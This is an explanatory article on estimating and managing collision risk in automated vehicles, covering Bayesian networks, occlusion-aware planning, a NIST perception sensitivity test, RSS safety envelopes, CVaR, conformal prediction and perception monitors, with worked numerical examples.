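Now suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and an obstacle appears 50 m ahead. Leaving out reaction time, the distance it needs to stop is

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × friction × 9.81)

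The braking distance is about 25.5 m on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and 136 m on ice with a coefficient of 0.15. After a "no ice" reading, there is still a 1.2% chance that the car is on ice, and in that case it hits an obstacle 50 m away at about 57 km/h. The average of the two distances, weighted by probability, doesn't show this risk because it is only 27 m, well within the 50 m available.

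The error is more serious after an "ice" reading. The average friction is then 0.61, which gives a stopping distance of 34 m. A planner that used this average would still calculate that the car can stop in time, although the chance of a crash is 30%. The road is either dry or icy, but the average describes a moderately slippery one.

The remedy is to calculate the risk separately for each possible value of the hidden factor and average only the results:

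risk = chance of ice × risk on ice + chance of dry road × risk on dry road

With one hidden factor this is easy. With twenty factors that influence one another, it needs a more organised method.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors joined by arrows, with a set of probabilities for each factor. An arrow from rain to grip means that grip depends directly on rain, and rain is then called a parent of grip. Each factor's probabilities depend only on its parents, so the probability of any complete combination is a product:

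probability of a combination = product of (probability of each factor's value, given the values of its parents)

As an invented example, take a network in which rain has arrows to both detection and grip.

| | When it rains (10% of the time) | When it is dry (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of late detection | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of low grip | 50% | 1% |

The chance of late detection and low grip together is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.01, or about 1.0%. Multiplying their overall rates, 3.8% and 5.9%, as if the two were independent would give 0.22%, less than a quarter of the true value.

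The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. Suppose the vehicle cannot measure rain or grip but registers that it is detecting objects late. Late detection is evidence of rain, so the chance of rain rises from 10% to 53%. Rain makes roads slippery, so the chance of low grip also rises, from 5.9% to 27%.

The other advantage of a network is that it needs fewer probabilities. A full table for 20 yes-or-no factors needs more than a million, while a network in which no factor has more than three parents needs at most 160. Engineers can also estimate each part of the network from a different source. Werling and colleagues had fleet data on other vehicles' positions and angles but not on their weights, so they added a factor for vehicle type (car or truck) and took the weights for each type from elsewhere.

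When factors are continuous or numerous, a computer estimates the risk by sampling. It first draws values for the factors that don't depend on any others, then for those that depend on them, ending with the injury. In an example with illustrative numbers, Werling and colleagues drew 100,000 samples for a scenario in which another vehicle partly blocks the lane. The resulting injury rate was about ten times the permitted total. In the samples, most of the risk came from the ego vehicle's speed, since a faster car detected the obstacle later, needed longer to stop and hit harder. The remedy was to limit the car's speed relative to traffic in the next lane.

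### Networks that run while driving

BMW used its networks during development. In *SINADRA* (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment), Reich and Trapp (2020) proposed running such networks in the vehicle, so that it could assess the present situation instead of always assuming the worst. Earlier methods mostly predicted other road users' behaviour from their current motion. SINADRA also uses surrounding conditions that tend to change behaviour, so it can raise its risk estimate before the motion changes.

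The follow-up paper, *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2021), turned the idea into open-source software and demonstrated it on the risk of a car ahead braking in the simulator CARLA. Applied to the rainy street from the opening section, with invented probabilities, its steps would run as follows:

1. The software recognises the type of situation, here following a car towards a pedestrian crossing, and selects the network for it.
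2. It enters what perception has found, including how certain each finding is. Perception might be 70% sure that somebody is waiting at the crossing.
3. The network calculates what the other driver is likely to do. If drivers brake hard 20% of the time when somebody is waiting and 1% of the time otherwise, the chance is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 14%.
4. The software generates possible paths for the car ahead, weighted by these probabilities.
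5. It compares them with the ego vehicle's own plan and calculates the risk.

A method that uses only the other car's motion would not react until that car slowed down. Using the 14% estimate allows an earlier reaction but adds a dependence on perception, because any error in the 70% carries over to the 14%.

*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) reviews work at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute. It places this risk monitor beside the normal driving software, where the monitor adjusts settings such as the minimum distance to other cars, which would otherwise stay fixed at a cautious value. The review describes the 2021 software as a proof of concept. Researchers later learned the prediction networks from data and used the approach in a logistics system. Two problems remain unsolved: finding all the relevant risk factors,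 and deciding where the combined result crosses from safe to unsafe.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) applies a related network to the perception system itself. The network combines operating conditions with the uncertainty of an object detector for automated parking. As the car drives, the network takes in current observations and returns the detector's expected performance and the variance of that estimate. The variance is useful because an expected detection rate of 90% is less reliable if it is based on only a few cases.

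### Updating beliefs over time

A single reading left a 1.2% chance of ice, and more readings can reduce it. A dynamic Bayesian network links each factor to its value a moment earlier. *Joint Belief and Intent Prediction for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (2015) explains that the Kalman filter used in trackers is a special case of this network. The general version has the same prediction and correction steps, but it can also handle factors that don't follow a bell curve, such as "ice or no ice".

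Suppose the ice sensor gives one reading per 100 m of road. From one stretch to the next, a dry road turns icy 1% of the time and an icy road turns dry 19% of the time, which keeps 5% of the road icy. After the first "no ice" reading, the chance of ice is 1.2%. It rises to 1.9% for the next stretch because the road may have changed, and a second "no ice" reading lowers it to 0.4%. Even after many such readings, the chance of ice on the next stretch, before the sensor reads it, never falls below 1% because a dry road can always turn icy.

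If the road then turns icy and the sensor detects it every time, the estimated chance of ice rises to 9% after one reading, 42% after two and 81% after three. A vehicle that waits until ice is more likely than not will drive on it for 300 m before responding, but one that acts on risk can respond to the first reading, which already raises the estimate to more than seven times the prediction for that stretch. These figures assume that sensor errors are independent, so they do not hold if a patch of clear ice looks like a wet road in every reading.

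The same arithmetic applies to other drivers' intentions. The network in *Learning-enabled multi-modal motion prediction in urban environments* (2023) has separate hidden factors for the manoeuvre expected under traffic law and the manoeuvre the driver intends. Suppose 2% of drivers fail to give way at a junction where they must. At 20 m from the line, 90% of those drivers have not begun to brake, compared with 10% of the drivers who will give way. If an approaching car has not begun to brake at that point, the chance that it will fail to give way rises from 2% to 16%.

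The survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes a method by Lefèvre and colleagues that uses this probability of a mismatch between intention and expectation as the measure of risk. This measure gives an early warning but doesn't capture expected harm, because a driver who ignores a give-way sign at an empty junction gets the same score as one who does so in front of a bus.

Exact calculation is usually impractical with several vehicles, so this network uses a particle filter. The filter keeps a large set of particles, each a guess about what everyone intends. With each measurement, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit and replaces those that don't. It can miss rare behaviour, just as Monte Carlo sampling can miss rare collisions.

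Sensing errors also make intentions harder to infer. *RACP* (2024), a planning method that updates its beliefs about another road user's intentions at every time step, assumes that the ego vehicle observes that road user's true position and motion. With real sensors, a noisy speed measurement can make it look as if a driver has decided not to stop. A filter can allow for this by assigning a wider range of likely measurements to each intention, but it then takes longer to tell the intentions apart.

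### Road users that the sensors cannot see

Sensors cannot measure anything hidden behind a parked van, so a filter has no object to update there. Planners therefore place a hypothetical road user, often called a phantom, in the hidden area and compute its reachable set, which is all the positions it could reach by a given time. The ego vehicle must be able to avoid this set or stop short of it.

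Suppose a phantom pedestrian could step out 20 m ahead on the rainy street. If the ego vehicle reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it can stop in time only from 39 km/h or less, so it has to slow from 54 km/h. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simplified version of this calculation that turns the hidden risk directly into a speed limit for the planner.

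The obvious objection is that this method is too cautious. If the phantom could step out 2 m ahead, the same calculation limits the vehicle to 9 km/h past every parked van. Planners can relax this limit in two main ways.

One approach is for the vehicle to remember what it has already seen. Suppose it has a clear view 40 m up an empty side road when a bus blocks the view. If cars there travel at up to 15 m/s, a hidden car could have advanced at most 15 m one second later, so the nearest 25 m must still be empty. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) tracks hidden road users in this way and adds a planner that considers what the vehicle will see next. The vehicle can keep moving as long as it could still respond safely if someone appeared, and it can rule out more possibilities as long as no one does. In a simulated scenario, the method guaranteed that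 the vehicle avoided collisions while driving less cautiously. The guarantee depends on the limits assumed for hidden road users, so it doesn't cover a car that exceeds the assumed top speed.

The other is to use probabilities. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody is behind the van, equally likely to be anywhere in the hidden area. As the ego vehicle moves forward, it sees nobody in four fifths of the area, and the chance falls to 1.0%. If perception misses one person in ten, the chance falls only to 1.5%. Multiplying this chance by the probability that the person steps out and by the severity gives a risk that the planner can compare with others, but someone has to supply the initial 5%. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) learns such values from recorded traffic to which the researchers added phantom vehicles.

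More ambitious methods plan over every belief state the vehicle might reach, or treat the encounter as a game between drivers. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* describes these methods as promising but too slow to compute as the number of road users grows. Research on worst-case methods continues, and *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) searches for the most dangerous path a hidden vehicle could take.

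### A test of rain, darkness and a blocked view

In February 2026, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a test of how such conditions combine, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They used CARLA to simulate a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) while five camera-based detectors looked for the sign. The car passed the test if the detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and then stayed at or above that level.

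The main set of 972 scenarios covered every combination of five weather and light settings, at three levels each, with four degrees of obstruction. Of the weather and light settings, fog and a low sun had the greatest effect. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction, such as trees and altered signs. The table shows one baseline and four of the difficult cases from the main set. In all four, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign.

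| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, sign in full view | Above 0.75 | Beyond 25.55 m |
| Clear day, sign partly hidden | About 0 | 13.55 m |
| Rainy night, sign partly hidden | About 0 | 12.55 m |
| Rainy, cloudy day, sign partly hidden | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Rain, fog, cloud and darkness, sign partly hidden | About 0 | 11 to 12 m |

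All three problems occur together on the rainy night. With a reaction time of one second, a car that recognises the sign at 12.55 m passes it before starting to brake. Confidence also fluctuated, rising to 0.68 at 16.55 m and falling to 0.55 three metres later before reaching 0.75. A planner that had begun to brake might have stopped braking during the dip.

On these figures, the ambulance accounts for most of the delay, although Vassilev and colleagues conclude that adverse factors compound one another. The ambulance alone delayed detection by at least 12 m, and rain and darkness added one more. The rainy day was slightly worse than the rainy night. Weather may have a larger effect when the sign is less hidden, since a detector that already fails cannot get much worse. The researchers chose these cases because performance was poor, so the cases do not show how often detectors fail.

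The pass mark is also based on dry-road grip in every scenario, including heavy rain, so it omits the effect of rain on stopping distance. In the paper's example of a wet road, with a friction coefficient of 0.25, the same car needs about 51 m to stop. Using that distance, the car on the rainy night recognised the sign 38 m too late rather than 13 m.

Two runs with a real car, in which a person stood partly in front of the sign, gave similar results. At 10 mph, the detectors found the sign early, but their confidence dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 m away before recovering. At 25 mph, all five missed it until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 m. They agreed with one another throughout that stretch, so agreement between detectors does not prove that they are right. The study is narrow because it covers one type of object, uses no lidar or radar, and relies mainly on simulated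 weather that Vassilev and colleagues describe as simplified.

### More combinations than data

Vassilev and colleagues call their decision to test every combination a fundamental limitation of the design. Adding five more settings at three levels each would have raised the number of scenarios from 972 to 236,196. They suggest using random sampling instead, or a search guided by the scenarios that caused the most trouble.

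Recorded drives have the opposite problem, since they contain plenty of ordinary conditions but few dangerous combinations. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) sorted a camera-based detector's results by weather and light, using labelled images from a large public driving dataset. The figures below are for people.

| Conditions | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
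| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The rates are low partly because a distant, half-hidden person counts as much as a nearby one in plain view. The overall rate is almost the same as the rate for clear days, and it can't be used to judge the rate in fog. The estimate for foggy dawn or dusk comes from only 22 people, and by the method that Herd and colleagues use, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 44%. Reporting this range is better than reporting a single average, because engineers can use it to decide where to collect more data or where to forbid driving until they have it.

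A network reduces the amount of data needed, but somebody must first decide which arrows to include. BMW's engineers did this with experiments on a test track, relying on the observation that in most systems a few factors and pairs of factors account for most of the effect. Werling and colleagues illustrate the method with four factors that might affect detection distance: another vehicle's angle, its sideways offset, the ego vehicle's speed and rain. They simulated data from a formula in which the angle has a strong effect at high speed and none at low speed. The angle seemed not to matter in 100 trials that changed one factor at a time, because those trials changed the angle only at low speed. A large effect appeared in 96 trials that covered all 16 combinations of high and low values.

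Screening can also discard a weak factor that makes several sensors fail together. Werling and colleagues therefore keep weak factors that affect several parts of the system.

### Probabilities that come from experts

Where data are missing, experts decide which arrows to draw and sometimes supply the probabilities. Leaving out an arrow between two factors is a strong assumption, because it treats them as unrelated once their parents are known. In the rain example, deleting the arrow from rain to grip would underestimate the chance of late detection with low grip by a factor of more than four, and nothing in the network would reveal the mistake.

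Engineers can at least vary the numbers to find out which ones matter. In the ice example, if the sensor detects 60% of icy roads instead of 80%, the chance of ice after a "no ice" reading doubles to 2.3%. If only the false alarm rate changes, from 10% to 20%, the chance rises to just 1.3%. An engineer with time for one set of tests should therefore measure how often the sensor misses ice. Guesses also matter less as data accumulate. When Herd and colleagues switched from a very pessimistic starting assumption to a very optimistic one, their estimate for clear days hardly changed, while their estimate for foggy dawn or dusk rose from 22% to 28%.

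Herd and colleagues, including Trapp, who helped to design SINADRA, argue that a single network for a whole vehicle is hard to build and maintain and prone to modelling errors. They prefer a separate model for each component, divided by situation. This approach can capture shared causes if engineers combine the components within each situation before averaging across situations. In the fog example, that means multiplying 10 by 4 for fog and 1 by 1 for clear weather. The approach misses any shared cause that the list of situations leaves out. Herd and colleagues tested only single components and left combining them to future work.

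In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that dynamic Bayesian networks suit complex traffic poorly because they depend on hand-picked features and a fixed list of states. A neural network can instead learn the relations, as *LADRI* (2024) does for risk assessment. This removes the need to guess each number, but it requires examples of the rare combinations that are missing from the data, and engineers cannot inspect the learned relations one by one as they can the arrows in a Bayesian network. A reasonable compromise is to learn common behaviour from data and keep well-understood physical links, such as the effect of ice on braking distance, as explicit formulas.

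### Relations that change

Even correct probabilities can go out of date as conditions change. The 5% chance of ice might be a winter average, while in a cold January it could be 20%. After the same "no ice" reading, the chance of ice would then be 5.3% instead of 1.2%. The chance also depends on location, since a bridge can freeze before the road on either side of it. A direct solution is to make season, temperature and location parents of ice in the network, but this requires data for more combinations of conditions.

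A software update can suddenly change the relationship between conditions and errors. Suppose a detector missed 1% of objects in 10,000 cases, and an update raises its miss rate to 3%. After 1,000 new cases, the pooled estimate is only 1.2%. If engineers count each old case as a tenth of a case, the estimate is 2.0%. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method weights old and new evidence equally and can therefore become overconfident, and they propose this kind of discounting as future work. However, discounting throws away good evidence when nothing has changed.

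For software changes, a better remedy is to run each new version on recorded sensor data. BMW's engineers did this with raw data from their track experiments, so they did not have to repeat the drives. This doesn't work for a new sensor, which would have produced different data, or for changes in traffic. Drift also weakens the formal guarantees that some safety methods offer, which usually depend on the future resembling the data.

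### Factors that the vehicle cannot observe in time

Some facts, such as road grip or who is behind a van, often become known too late to use. Indirect evidence can arrive sooner. For example, a network can estimate grip by combining air temperature, spray and the movements of cars ahead. Schneider and colleagues would also use information from other vehicles and roadside equipment. A car that has just skidded on a bend could warn those behind it, provided they can judge how reliable the message is.

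The vehicle's current conditions may also be uncertain, which affects what can be learned from its observations. Herd and colleagues divide each observation among the possible conditions in proportion to their probabilities. If the probability of fog is 80% and the vehicle misses an object, the miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 of a miss in clear weather. Wrong labels distort the estimates for rare conditions most. If 100 observations from clear days, about 2% of the total for those days, were mislabeled as foggy dawn or dusk, the estimated detection rate for that condition would rise from 25% to about 57%.

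When no evidence arrives in time, the vehicle has to base its decision on the whole range of possibilities. In the ice example, it has to plan for a 1.2% chance of needing 136 m to stop, even though the most likely stopping distance is 25.5 m.

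## How can a vehicle drive safely on a risk estimate that may be wrong?

A vehicle that always left 136 m to stop would be safe on hidden ice, but it would hold up the cars behind it on dry roads. Any protection against a wrong estimate has a similar drawback, usually needless braking or slow progress. The available methods differ in what they guarantee, what assumptions the guarantee depends on, and how much road they need.

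### The safety envelope

The simplest approach uses no risk estimate. Engineers fix a safety envelope, the set of minimum distances that let a vehicle avoid a crash under stated assumptions, and the vehicle responds whenever something comes closer. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed the best-known version, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They accept that no car can avoid every crash, since a car surrounded by others can't escape if one swerves into it. They therefore designed RSS for a car that never causes a crash and that allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

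For one car following another, the rule covers a single bad case. The lead car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The ego vehicle accelerates throughout its response time, because it may have been speeding up, and then brakes at a moderate rate. To avoid a collision it needs

required gap = own speed × response time + ½ × acceleration × response time² + (own speed + acceleration × response time)² ÷ (2 × own braking) − (lead speed)² ÷ (2 × lead braking)

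or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and the lead car at 8 m/s². The four terms are 10, 0.25, 55.1 and 25 m, so the required gap is 40.4 m.

While the gap is larger than this, RSS places no limit on the ego vehicle. Once the gap falls short, the vehicle must begin braking at 4 m/s² or more within half a second and keep braking until the gap is long enough again or the vehicle has stopped. The formula rules out a collision during that time, so every dangerous episode ends safely and the next one begins from a safe gap. By induction, the proof covers a drive of any length. The proof also applies to each neighbouring car separately, and the ego vehicle obeys the strictest of the resulting limits.

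The proof fails if the lead car brakes harder than 8 m/s². Assuming a higher limit makes that less likely but lengthens the required gap. With no limit, the ego vehicle has to treat every car ahead as stationary, and the gap grows to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the limit because it determines which mistakes by others count as reasonable.

The rule can also make the ride uncomfortable, because the responses it prescribes can be harsh, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, notes. One set of parameter values also can't suit every road. On ice, the ego vehicle might brake at only 1.5 m/s², which raises the required gap from 40.4 m to 132 m if the lead car has better grip. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) concludes that people would not want a car that always kept the icy distance. It proposes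 dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into small regions, such as flat dry road and icy hill, and proving safety in each with its own limits. The vehicle could still pick the wrong region, for example if it fails to detect ice, which the previous section gave a 1.2% chance.

### Widening the envelope for sensor error

The RSS formula uses measured speeds, so a vehicle can obey the rule and still keep too short a gap if a measurement is wrong. If perception measures the lead car's speed as 20 m/s when it is 19 m/s, the ego vehicle keeps a gap of 40.4 m but needs 42.8 m. In the rule's worst case, it would then hit the lead car at about 16 km/h.

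Overestimating the risk causes needless braking. Suppose the ego vehicle follows the lead car at a safe distance of 42 m and measures its speed with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. In about a quarter of independent measurements, the measured speed will be low enough to raise the required gap above 42 m, and the rule will require braking.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensor error separately from the safety envelope, by having at least two independent subsystems detect every object. Fog and other shared causes of error make the subsystems less independent. Later researchers have instead included sensor error in the envelope.

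Perceptual-uncertainty RSS, introduced in *PURSS* (2020), replaces the single object list with a set of possible worlds. The vehicle may take an action only if RSS would allow it in every world in the set, as Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) explain in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*. The confidence that the set contains the true world is then a lower bound on the probability that the action is safe. In the example, the lead car's speed is at least 17.7 m/s with 99% confidence, so the ego vehicle keeps a gap of 45.9 m. If a minimum for the actual gap also holds with 99% confidence, both minimums hold at least 98% of the time, however the two errors are related.

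In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) limit the probability that a vehicle's safety envelope is smaller than the one it would use with perfect perception. They set this limit with a chosen risk level. With a normally distributed speed error of 1 m/s, a risk level of 10% gives a gap of 43.5 m, 1% gives 45.9 m and 0.1% gives 47.5 m. They compared the method with several other safety architectures in a simulated motorway merge, and found that developers could use the risk level to adjust the balance between safety and progress while accounting for perception uncertainty.

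Measurement noise increases the following distance for two reasons. The safety envelope must be wider in case the lead car is slower than it seems, and the ego vehicle must stay far enough outside that envelope to avoid braking at every stray measurement. To keep needless triggers to 1% of measurements, it would have to follow at about 51 m, over 10 m more than with perfect perception. Other drivers will often pull into a gap that long, and each time the ego vehicle has to brake to restore it.

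### Worst-case sets of positions

RSS accounts for one bad manoeuvre per situation, whereas set-based methods account for every possible one. They calculate the reachable set, which the previous section introduced for hidden road users, for every object on the list. The vehicle may follow any path that stays clear of these sets.

A car moving at 10 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s² could be anywhere from 6 to 39 m further on after three seconds. If perception may be wrong by 1 m in position and 1 m/s in speed, the range grows to between 4 and 43 m. These ranges grow so fast over time that a planner predicting several seconds ahead in busy traffic soon finds no free road. Planners therefore usually shorten the horizon or assume that other drivers follow certain traffic rules.

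The guarantee is strong because no combination of permitted movements can cause a crash, but it requires a maximum sensor error, which real sensors don't have. Theunisse (2024) addressed this problem in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties*. The thesis started from a planner that remembers which hidden areas must still be empty, which had worked in simulation with perfect input but was unsafe on a real robot. Theunisse measured the errors of the robot's lidar, position estimate and steering, added the computing and communication delays, and enlarged the sets to match. Lidar range errors, for example, rose steeply when the beam met a surface at an inclination of more than 70 degrees.

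The user of Theunisse's planner has to choose a confidence level for each error, so the guarantee depends on how well those levels are chosen. In the robot experiments, remembering what had been visible cut the time to cross an intersection by 2.2 seconds. Theunisse also removed the allowances for error one at a time and found that the allowance for errors in working out the field of view slowed the robot most. The time saved depends on the robot and the layout, but engineers can use the ranking as a hint about where better sensing would help.

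*Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors* (2021) explicitly combines guarantees with probabilities. Its planner limits the probability that the vehicle will be outside the set of provably safe states at any point between the last place it could still stop and the place where it has safely cleared the conflict. The chance that perception as a whole is unreliable adds directly to this residual risk. If perception fails 1 time in 1,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000, no plan can meet the limit, however cautious it is.

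### Limits on collision probability

Many planners drop the worst case and simply limit the probability of a violation, which control engineers call a chance constraint. If the error is normally distributed, the limit turns into an ordinary safety margin, as in *Probabilistic Safety-Assured Adaptive Merging Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021):

margin = multiplier × standard deviation of the error

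The multiplier is 1.64 for a 5% limit, 2.33 for 1% and 4.75 for one in a million. The planner can then act as if everything on the road were certain and every obstacle were slightly closer.

A vehicle can keep a smaller gap if it limits the overall probability of failure instead of allowing for the worst value of each input. Suppose the errors in the measured gap and the lead car's speed are independent, with standard deviations of 1 m and 1 m/s, and the permitted failure rate is 1%. Allowing for each error separately, with a 0.5% chance of exceeding each allowance, adds 8.6 m to the required gap. Using both distributions together adds about 6 m, because both errors are seldom bad at once.

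A safety margin can be too small if the assumed error distribution is wrong. Suppose the error in a measured gap has a standard deviation of 1 m for 99% of the time, but 5 m for the remaining 1%, perhaps because of spray. A margin of 4.75 m, meant to fail once in a million times, then fails about 1,700 times in a million. Ordinary test drives would barely reveal the difference. A limit on collision probability also offers less protection when measurements are very poor, because the possible positions spread over a wider area and the calculated probability of a collision falls. This effect is called probability dilution.

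Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, also object that a chance constraint ignores how bad the outcomes are when it is violated. If the constraint allows a 5% chance of violation, a manoeuvre with a 4% chance of a scratch and one with a 4% chance of a fatal crash both pass.

### The mean of the worst outcomes

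Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, accounts for the severity of those outcomes. It is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes, or another chosen share. If a scratch has a severity of 1 and a bad crash has a severity of 50, the first manoeuvre has a CVaR of (0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 0) ÷ 0.05 = 0.8, and the second has a CVaR of 40.

CVaR is also more sensitive to a long tail than a probability limit is. In the example with occasional spray, including the bad 1% raises the margin for a 5% limit only from 1.64 to 1.68 m, but it raises the average of the worst 5% of errors from 2.06 to 2.31 m.

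Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. If a crash is less likely than that share and every other outcome counts as no harm, CVaR equals expected harm divided by the share. With a share of 5%, it is 20 times the expected harm, so it ranks manoeuvres exactly as expected harm does. Planners therefore usually apply CVaR to something that varies all the time, such as how far the vehicle intrudes on a safe distance.

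Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, apply CVaR to traffic signs, where some mistakes are much worse than others. Their method estimates how likely each reading of a sign is, looks up the penalty for acting on a wrong one, and chooses the reading with the lowest CVaR. In an invented example, perception is 90% sure that a sign is a speed limit and 10% sure that it is a stop sign. The penalty is 50 for ignoring a stop sign and 5 for stopping at a speed limit sign. Over the worst 20% of outcomes, the average penalty is 25 for treating the sign as a speed limit and 5 for stopping. The vehicle therefore stops, although the stop is unnecessary nine times out of ten. Liu and colleagues report clear safety gains in their case studies with noisy, low-resolution signs, but the result depends on a table of penalties that the user has to supply.

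CVaR needs an error distribution just as a chance constraint does, and it depends even more on the tail, where data are thinnest.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids assuming any distribution. Developers take a set of recorded drives, called calibration data, and measure how wrong the vehicle's predictions were in each. They sort the errors by size and use one of them as the margin. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, give the rule for choosing it:

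place in the ranking = (number of examples + 1) × (1 − permitted failure rate), rounded up

With 99 examples and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the next drive comes from the same conditions as the recordings, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked together, so it falls at or below the margin with a probability of at least 95%. This holds however poor the prediction software is, because poor predictions only make the margin larger.

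The method needs a lot of data when failures must be very rare. A failure rate of 1% requires at least 99 examples, and a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999. With fewer examples, the position given by the formula is past the end of the list, so the margin becomes infinite.

Coverage, the share of cases in which the true error stays within the margin, also holds only on average. Suppose the margin covers 98% of drives in clear weather and 38% in fog, and fog makes up 5% of driving. The overall coverage is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 38% = 95%, which meets a 95% target, but the true error exceeds the margin in 62% of drives in fog. Developers can calibrate the margin separately for each condition, but they then need data from each one.

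The average is also over all the calibration sets that developers might have collected, but they have only one. With 99 examples and a 5% failure rate, there is a 1 in 20 chance of drawing a set that gives true coverage below 91%. Binny and Dixit use a version of the guarantee that accounts for this.

The guarantee no longer applies if conditions drift. When fog rises from 5% to 30% of driving in the example, coverage drops from 95% to 80%, and the calculation doesn't show the drop. *When Environments Shift* (2026) proposes robust margins that stay valid under such changes. In simulations of moving agents that avoid one another, these margins maintained coverage under several kinds of shift. They include a reserve for the shift. If new conditions can change the probability of any event by at most two percentage points, calibrating for 97% coverage preserves 95%. However, the size of the shift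 is hard to know in advance, and an unexpected fog bank can easily cause a larger one than the reserve covers.

Some drift comes from the vehicle's own caution. Developers usually record calibration data with a planner that ignores uncertainty. Once they add the margin, the ego vehicle keeps further away, other drivers respond differently, and the recorded errors no longer apply. Binny and Dixit therefore recalibrate in rounds. They drive with the current margin, record the new errors, calculate a new margin and repeat. The margin settles if each change causes a smaller change in the next round, but it may never settle if the changes grow. For example, if each change is half the previous one, a margin that starts at 2 m goes to 3, 3.5 and 3.75 m and settles at 4 m.

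In simulations with two or three interacting agents, this method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods without making the vehicle overly cautious. On real roads, each round would require a new fleet test, and traffic would have to stay otherwise unchanged in the meantime.

Eom and Ersal combine conformal prediction with CVaR. In their simplest case, the margin is the mean of the worst recorded prediction errors plus an allowance for one error not yet recorded. If that error could exceed the margin by 10 m and the mean covers the worst 5% of errors, the allowance is about 2 m with 100 recordings and 0.2 m with 1,000. They simulated a vehicle avoiding stationary and moving obstacles while assuming the wrong error distribution. Their controller was safer than an ordinary risk-aware controller and needed less computing time. The method's guarantee still holds only if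 new drives resemble the recorded ones.

### Monitoring perception

All of these margins always apply, even though perception works well the great majority of the time. A perception monitor is a second, simpler program that looks for signs that perception is failing, so that the vehicle can reserve its most cautious driving for those times.

Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, built such a monitor at Intel Labs. It divides the road into a grid and marks the cells where the lidar detects an obstacle. An object on the list with no marked cells under it may be a false alarm, and marked cells that belong to no object suggest a missed detection. A second check compares each object's movement with what is physically possible. If no car can accelerate or brake at more than 8 m/s², frames are a tenth of a second apart and each speed reading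 is uncertain by 1 m/s, the check flags any change in speed of more than 2.2 m/s between frames.

Buerkle and colleagues use a speed error of 3 m/s and a position error of 1 m as benchmarks for errors that usually matter. In the car-following example, overstating the lead car's speed by 3 m/s would leave the automated vehicle about 7 m short of the gap it needs. When they injected errors into simulated drives, their monitor missed few of them and raised few false alarms. They acknowledge that any monitor simpler than the system it checks can catch only some of that system's errors. Theirs can't reliably detect when the system perceives an object as closer than it is, but that error mostly makes the vehicle more careful.

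When the monitor flags a speed as implausible, the planner can fall back on a worst-case assumption, such as a stationary lead car and a gap of 65.4 m. Doing this at every perception fault would make the vehicle brake constantly, since most faults do no harm. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore judge each failure by its effect on what the vehicle is about to do. Their monitor works in four steps:

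1. A failure detector finds that something is wrong and identifies the faulty part. For example, the radar has picked up an obstacle that the camera missed, and the system has wrongly discarded the radar's detection.
2. The monitor builds a plausible alternative scene, here one that includes the obstacle.
3. It samples 1,000 possible futures for each scene, assuming that the ego vehicle keeps to its current plan, and scores how dangerous each one is.
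4. It raises an alarm if the plan is much riskier in the alternative scene than in the perceived one.
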